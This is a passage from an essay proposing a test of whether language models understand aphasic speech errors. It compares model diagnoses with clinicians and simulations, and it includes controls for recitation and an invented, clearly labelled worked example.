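The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. When asked why, they seldom mentioned the word pairs, and said, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. In another experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

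Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what causes it, which outsiders share. The tests of privileged access suggest something similar about models, so a false self-explanation doesn't show that a model understands less than a person does. But someone who wants to know why the model changed "mat" still can't rely on the model's explanation alone.

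People know some things about themselves that an observer doesn't. A speaker who says "mat" usually knows that she meant "cat", even if she can't tell whether she chose the wrong word or got a sound wrong. A clinician who diagnoses the error has to infer both the intended word and the source of the error. She does this without examining her own speech system. She compares the response with the target, considers the patient's other errors and applies a theory she learned from books, teachers and earlier patients.

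A model can learn the theory from textbooks and still understand it, provided it can apply the theory to errors that the textbooks don't contain, as a clinician has to. Its score should be compared with those of clinicians, who often disagree about the symptoms in a transcript, rather than with a perfect answer key. The model's confidence in its diagnosis isn't good evidence of understanding, since Chen and colleagues note that even people's sense of understanding is an unreliable guide to their actual understanding.

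### What agreement with a taxonomy could support

Aphasia taxonomies describe speakers, so comparing a model's answers with them can test only the model's theory of speakers' errors. How strongly a high score supports the claim that the model has such a theory depends on what we take understanding to be. If understanding is an ability, success across many new words, patients and languages would be most of what researchers need to show. If it depends on what is inside the model, the same success is only indirect evidence, and researchers would also need to find internal features or circuits like those that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

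Understanding a taxonomy is also different from understanding the errors it classifies. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory has to be true to provide understanding. Physicists learn from imagining frictionless surfaces, for example, although none exist. The two-step model of naming may be a useful simplification like this, or it may be wrong about how many levels there are. If it is wrong, a language model that agreed with it perfectly would have learned the researchers' theory, including its mistakes.

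A language model would give better evidence of understanding if it predicted something the taxonomy doesn't already contain. Dell, Schwartz and colleagues did this when they used one patient's naming errors to help predict how well the patient would repeat words. A language model could try this with new patients. If its diagnoses led to better predictions than the patients' overall severity alone, those diagnoses would probably reflect something about the patients and not just the wording of the textbooks.

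## A combined test of explanations against aphasic error taxonomies

Researchers could now use published parts to build most of the comparison that Portillo López proposed. A model would correct faulty sentences, explain each correction in three ways, and diagnose the same error in speakers with different histories. Nobody appears to have run this test, and the worked example uses invented results.

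### Where the errors would come from

The test needs errors with known sources, which no single kind of material supplies.

| Material | What researchers know | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' naming errors | The target and the type of error | The level that failed |
| Simulated errors | The target and the level that failed | Whether people fail in the same way |
| Ordinary slips of the tongue | Usually the intended word | The level, if the error fits more than one |
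| Typing errors in copied text | The target | Whether the writer slipped or misread |
| Correct sentences | That nothing went wrong | Nothing |

The best source of patients' errors is the Moss Aphasia Psycholinguistics Project Database. Castro (2025), in *Databases for the Study of Aphasia*, reports that it contains individual responses to the Philadelphia Naming Test. Registration is free, according to the Moss Rehabilitation Research Institute's *Philadelphia Naming Test* web page. Most responses are single words, so researchers would have to write a sentence around each one, such as "The mat meows" for a patient who called a cat "mat". Although the patient never said that sentence and might not have made the same error in it, the target word is certain.

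Testing errors of grammar would require the real sentences in AphasiaBank. According to TalkBank's *AphasiaBank* page, access is restricted to members, students have to apply through a faculty adviser, and the repository is under review for possible changes. A first version of the test could leave out errors of grammar, because researchers still disagree about what causes agrammatism and so could not agree on an answer key.

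Simulated errors are useful because researchers can see which step failed. Walker and Hickok (2015), in *Bridging computational approaches to speech production*, describe the small network that implements the two-step model of naming. It contains six words: the target (say, "cat"), one word related in meaning ("dog"), two that differ from the target only in their first sound ("mat" and "hat"), and two unrelated words ("log" and "fog"). Researchers can weaken the connections and record which word the network selects before it assembles the sounds. If the target is "cat" and the network produces "mat", word choice failed if it had selected "mat", and sound assembly failed if it had selected "cat".

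Anyone can run the network on a public website, the Auditory & Language Neuroscience Lab's *Computational Models of Aphasia*, and set the connection strengths, the number of trials and the random seed. But the published procedure only counts types of response, so researchers would need their own version that saves each selected word and its sounds. They would also have to check the output against a dictionary, because the network can produce real words it doesn't contain, such as "fat" from the f of "fog" and the rest of "cat".

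The labels on simulated errors are exact only for the simulation. Walker and Hickok's own later model, which has separate auditory and motor parts, fits conduction aphasia better than the two-step model because similar-sounding words compete more strongly in it while the speaker is choosing a word. The two models could therefore trace the same patient's "mat" to different levels. Researchers should fit both to each simulated speaker and keep only the errors that both models trace to the same level.

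Damaged language models would be a poorer source because, as Yang and colleagues found, they rarely make formal errors, the most useful kind here.

Testing a model on ordinary speakers' errors would show whether it treats every mistake as a symptom. *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* (Alderete, 2025) describes a publicly downloadable collection of more than 10,000 English slips, most of them from podcasts. About 14% of the sound substitutions could also be word substitutions, because the result is a real word, and about 6% of the word substitutions could be sound errors. The database records these alternatives, so a grader could accept either answer. It also marks nearby words that may have caused the slip. If someone said "The mat sat on the mat" but meant "The cat sat on the mat", a good explanation of the slip's source would mention the second "mat".

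Two other collections could provide less familiar slips. MPI for Psycholinguistics' *The MPI archives & databases* page offers the Fromkin Speech Error Database, but advises against downloading more than 500 entries at once. Utrecht University's *Utrecht corpus of speech errors* (2024) contains 2,455 Dutch errors with their intended targets. Typing errors are easy to collect by having people copy a text.

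### Controls against recitation

Open databases are convenient, but models may have trained on them. They may also have trained on the naming test's scoring protocol, which is free to download, and "mat" for "cat" is a stock example. The main items should therefore be new, either from simulations with new words or from patients' unpublished responses.

New items also have to be kept out of models' training data. TalkBank's *Ground Rules* allow researchers to upload data to services such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's only with storage switched off, and forbid posting password-protected data elsewhere. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Public Research Dataset Releases* (2025) page sets similar terms for a corpus of English learners' speech, and gives the leaking of test data to language models as the reason. But other researchers can't easily check a test whose items are secret. A reasonable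 compromise would be to publish half the items and compare later models' scores on the two halves.

Researchers can also measure recitation directly by changing a familiar item so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. *When Names Disappear* (2025) did something similar with computer programs by giving models new inputs. The models sometimes returned memorised outputs instead of working out the new ones. Replacing the familiar names in the programs made this much rarer and often stopped it. For speech errors, researchers could keep the response "mat" but change the picture from a cat to a rug. A model that still calls "mat" a formal error is probably reciting.

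#### Changing the names of the categories

A model may also rely on what it associates with a category's name and ignore the definition in the prompt. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes simple checks for this, such as whether a model can label the examples in its own instructions and whether its answers change when the categories are reordered. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) ran the second check on 312 news items about political events. Reversing the order alone changed 21.2% of the answers. A test of diagnoses should therefore present each item at least twice, with the levels in opposite orders, and average the answers.

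Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved every definition to a different category name. In reports of protests, Mistral 7B kept the original label in 56% of cases and followed the new definition in 11%. The figures were 21% and 13% for political violence, and 30% and 3% for party platforms. In a smaller test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also kept the original labels more often than it followed the new definitions on all three. Both models are old, and current ones may follow definitions better.

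But swapping familiar names is a harsh test, because people would probably find it confusing too. Neutral names such as "type K" are fairer. The researchers would have to remove the old names everywhere, which is easy to get wrong. He and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions and some of their definitions still contained the old names. Any worked examples in the prompt would also need the new names. When Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match the moved definitions, the models followed the new scheme much more often.

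Even when the categories have neutral names, a model could recognise "type K: a real word that resembles the target only in sound" as the formal error and repeat what textbooks say about it. A harder version of the test would also change the boundaries between categories. For example, type K could be any real word that rhymes with the target, whatever its meaning. It would include "mat" and "rat" for "cat", but not "cap". No existing taxonomy has this category, so a model would have to apply the definition.

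#### The same error in two speakers

The most informative control keeps the error the same but changes the speaker's history so that the right diagnosis also changes. Suppose two people name the same pictures.

| Picture | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon | "spoom" | "fork" |
| Key | "tee" | "lock" |
| Horse | "horf" | "cow" |
| Cat | "mat" | "mat" |

Speaker A probably chose "cat" and got the first sound wrong. Speaker B more likely chose the wrong word, since B's other errors are all real words related to the target. The same learned label for "mat" therefore can't be right for both speakers.

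The simulation can supply the correct probabilities. Researchers would run one network with weak connections between words and sounds, and another with weak connections between meanings and words. They would collect the runs in which each network produced "mat" and calculate

P(sounds | "mat", history) = runs that selected "cat" / all runs that produced "mat"

A real history would need perhaps 20 responses, because four errors are weak evidence about a speaker.

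A model could still pass by blaming whichever level accounts for most of the earlier errors. There are two ways to detect this. One is to include targets such as "octopus", for which a real-word error like "otter" probably comes from word choice even in speaker A. The other is to leave out the naming errors, so that the model has no list to copy from, and state only how well the speaker repeats words. Martin and Dell note that repetition depends heavily on the connections between words and sounds, and not on those between meanings and words. Poor repetition should therefore move the diagnosis of "mat" towards the sounds level.

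The researchers also need a control in which the speaker's history changes but the correct diagnosis doesn't. They could give speaker A the same kinds of error on different pictures. If the diagnosis changes as much as it did between A and B, the model is reacting to any change in the prompt.

#### Sentences with no error

The test also needs correct sentences, which are missing from Portillo López's results. Some should follow a history full of errors, because those errors may lead a model to report a mistake where there is none. Others should look wrong only out of context, such as "The dog meows" in a story about a dog that imitates cats.

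### Procedure and comparison groups

Each item would go through four steps.

1. The model corrects the sentence or confirms that it is correct. It sees no history and no mention of aphasia.
2. In a copy of that conversation, it gives the rule explanation.
3. In a second copy, it learns the target and the speaker's history, and gives the source explanation as probabilities.
4. In a third copy, it gives the self-explanation.

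The separate copies keep one explanation from influencing another. Otherwise, a model that had just attributed speaker A's errors to sound might say that it had used sound to make the correction. Supplying the intended word in the third step keeps a wrong guess about it from affecting the diagnosis.

For "mat", the model might assign 2% to the message, 25% to word choice, 0% to grammar, 65% to sounds and 8% to articulation. The model also needs a "none of these" option, which would be right for typing errors and for errors by learners who never knew the correct form.

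Clinicians and students of speech-language pathology would give source explanations for the same items. The students are a useful comparison because they have read the textbooks but diagnosed few patients. Some of each group should receive the neutral category names, since a drop in the model's score would mean little if clinicians' scores dropped just as far.

The simplest baseline is a program with fixed rules. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* describes one that answers the naming test's three questions about each response, using databases of related words and a count of shared speech sounds. It agreed with the consensus of two human raters on more than 97% of responses. Casilio and colleagues' program ParAlg could serve as a second baseline. Neither program has any model of how people speak, so naming the type of error correctly is, alone, very little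 evidence that a language model has one.

The researchers could have the program turn error types into diagnoses by attributing semantic errors to word choice, nonword errors to sounds, and formal errors equally to both.

### Scoring

For patients' errors, the main score is kappa between the model's most probable level and the level an expert panel chose. Clinicians who were not on the panel take the same test, and their kappa is the human ceiling.

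The simulated errors allow a check on the probabilities themselves. The network can fail only at word choice or sounds, so the researchers first rescale the model's answer to those two levels. In the example above, the probability of a failure at the sounds level becomes 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.25), or 0.72. They then calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

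Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of errors, p is the stated probability of a failure at the sounds level, and o is 1 if that level failed and 0 if word choice did. Lower scores are better. An answer of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the sounds level failed and 0.81 if word choice did. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The effect of the history is the difference between the average answers for the two speakers:

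shift = mean P(sounds | history A) − mean P(sounds | history B)

Self-explanations need a different kind of evidence. If an open model's explanation for replacing "mat" with "cat" is that the words sound alike, researchers can remove information about sound from its activations and have it correct the sentence again. If the explanations are accurate, corrections should change more often when the explanation was about sound than when it was about something else. The two groups of sentences must contain the same types of error, because information about sound may matter more for some types regardless of the explanation. Removing an equal amount of random information would show how much of the effect comes from general damage to the model.

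### A worked example with 200 items

Suppose researchers test an open model on 80 naming errors by patients, 60 simulated errors, 30 ordinary errors and 30 correct sentences. The 60 simulated errors are 30 formal errors that each appear twice, once with history A and once with history B.

The model does not seem to treat every mistake as a symptom of aphasia. It leaves 28 of the 30 correct sentences unchanged, agrees with the database on 16 of 20 slips of the tongue, and answers "none of these" for 8 of 10 typing errors.

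On the 80 patients' errors, the expert panel attributes 44 to word choice and 36 to sounds. The model attributes 46 to word choice and 34 to sounds, and it agrees with the panel on 66. Agreement by chance would be (44/80) × (46/80) + (36/80) × (34/80), or about 0.51. Kappa is therefore

(0.825 − 0.5075) / (1 − 0.5075) ≈ 0.64

The model agrees with the panel on 64 errors when the levels have neutral names, compared with 66 when they have the familiar names, so its agreement depends little on the familiar names.

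In the simulation, the sounds level had failed in 24 of the 30 errors with history A and in 6 of the 30 with history B. The correct shift is therefore 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The model's average answers are 0.85 for A and 0.43 for B, a shift of 0.42. When the researchers change the pictures in the history but not the kinds of error, the model's answers move by only 0.03. The table compares the model with the other groups.

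| | Kappa on patients' errors | Shift between histories | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Students | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Program with fixed rules | 0.62 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Language model | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Kappa alone is a poor way to judge the language model, because the program with fixed rules scores almost as well. But the program gives the same answer for both speakers, while the model changes its diagnosis about as much as the clinicians do. The model still attributes speaker B's errors to the sounds too often. Its Brier score could improve, since someone who knew the correct probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 would score 0.16.

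Finally, the researchers choose 40 corrections that the model explained by similarity of sound and 40 that it explained in another way, with the two groups matched for type of error. Removing information about sound changes 8 corrections in the first group and 7 in the second. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to +20.

The model has a usable theory of speakers' errors, at least for naming. There is no good evidence that its self-explanations are accurate, but the interval is too wide to conclude that they are inaccurate. Without targets such as "octopus", the researchers also couldn't have ruled out that the model simply attributed errors to the level that had caused most of the earlier ones.

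### What each pattern of results would support

The invented results match the third row of this table. The rows apply only if the model did well on patients' errors with the usual names and left most correct sentences unchanged.

| Neutral names | Change of history | Intervention on the stated reason | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement collapses | Diagnosis stays the same | No link to the self-explanation | Recited labels |
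| Agreement holds | Diagnosis stays the same | No link to the self-explanation | A working classification of errors, but no theory of their sources |
| Agreement holds | Diagnosis moves about as far as it should | No link to the self-explanation | A usable theory of speakers' errors |
| Agreement collapses | Diagnosis stays the same | Corrections change mainly when the model cited that reason | Accurate self-report, with recited diagnoses |
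| Agreement holds | Diagnosis moves about as far as it should | Corrections change mainly when the model cited that reason | Both a usable theory and accurate self-report |

Real results would be less tidy. A model might shift its diagnosis by a third of the correct amount, which is better than a fixed rule but worse than the students. The researchers should decide before the test how large a shift would count as success. The clinicians' shift is a sensible standard, because 20 responses may not be enough for anyone to infer the simulation's correct answer.

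A program that applied Bayes' rule to the history could match the third row without producing language, so none of the patterns is evidence of human-like processing.

### How many items the test needs

Two hundred items are enough for some of these comparisons but far too few for others. With 80 errors from patients, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.64 runs from about 0.48 to 0.81, which includes the scores of the clinicians, the students and the program. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 900 errors. At a minute per error, each clinician would need 15 hours, so the researchers would probably have to divide the errors among several people.

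The errors should also come from many patients. If the 80 errors came from four patients, with 20 each, and the results for errors by the same patient correlated at 0.1, the sample would carry only as much information as

80 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 28

independent errors.

The contrast between histories needs fewer items because each error is compared with itself. If the shift varies between errors with a standard deviation of 0.21, 30 pairs give a confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.50, which is clearly above zero. The intervention would need about 270 corrections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17.5% to 27.5% in the share of corrections that change.

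The parts of the test that need no human raters can use large samples, as in Mayne and colleagues' study. Expert time is scarcer, and Roll and colleagues had more than one expert rating for only a small share of their texts.

### The weakest step

The intervention is the part of the test most likely to mislead, and adding more items wouldn't fix that. "The two words sound alike" doesn't identify a component of the model, so the researchers have to decide which component to remove. Models can hold more than one kind of information about sound, as Kim and Lee found for "a" and "an", and removing the wrong kind could lead researchers to conclude that a true self-explanation was false. The model might also have a second way of reaching "cat", such as the verb "meows", that it uses only when the first is unavailable.

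Researchers could first check the method on models whose basis for correcting words is known. They might train one copy of a small model to correct words by sound and another to correct them by context, using sentences in which sound and context lead to different corrections. Removing information about sound should disrupt the first copy much more than the second. If it doesn't, the same intervention can't be used to judge a model's explanation of its own corrections.
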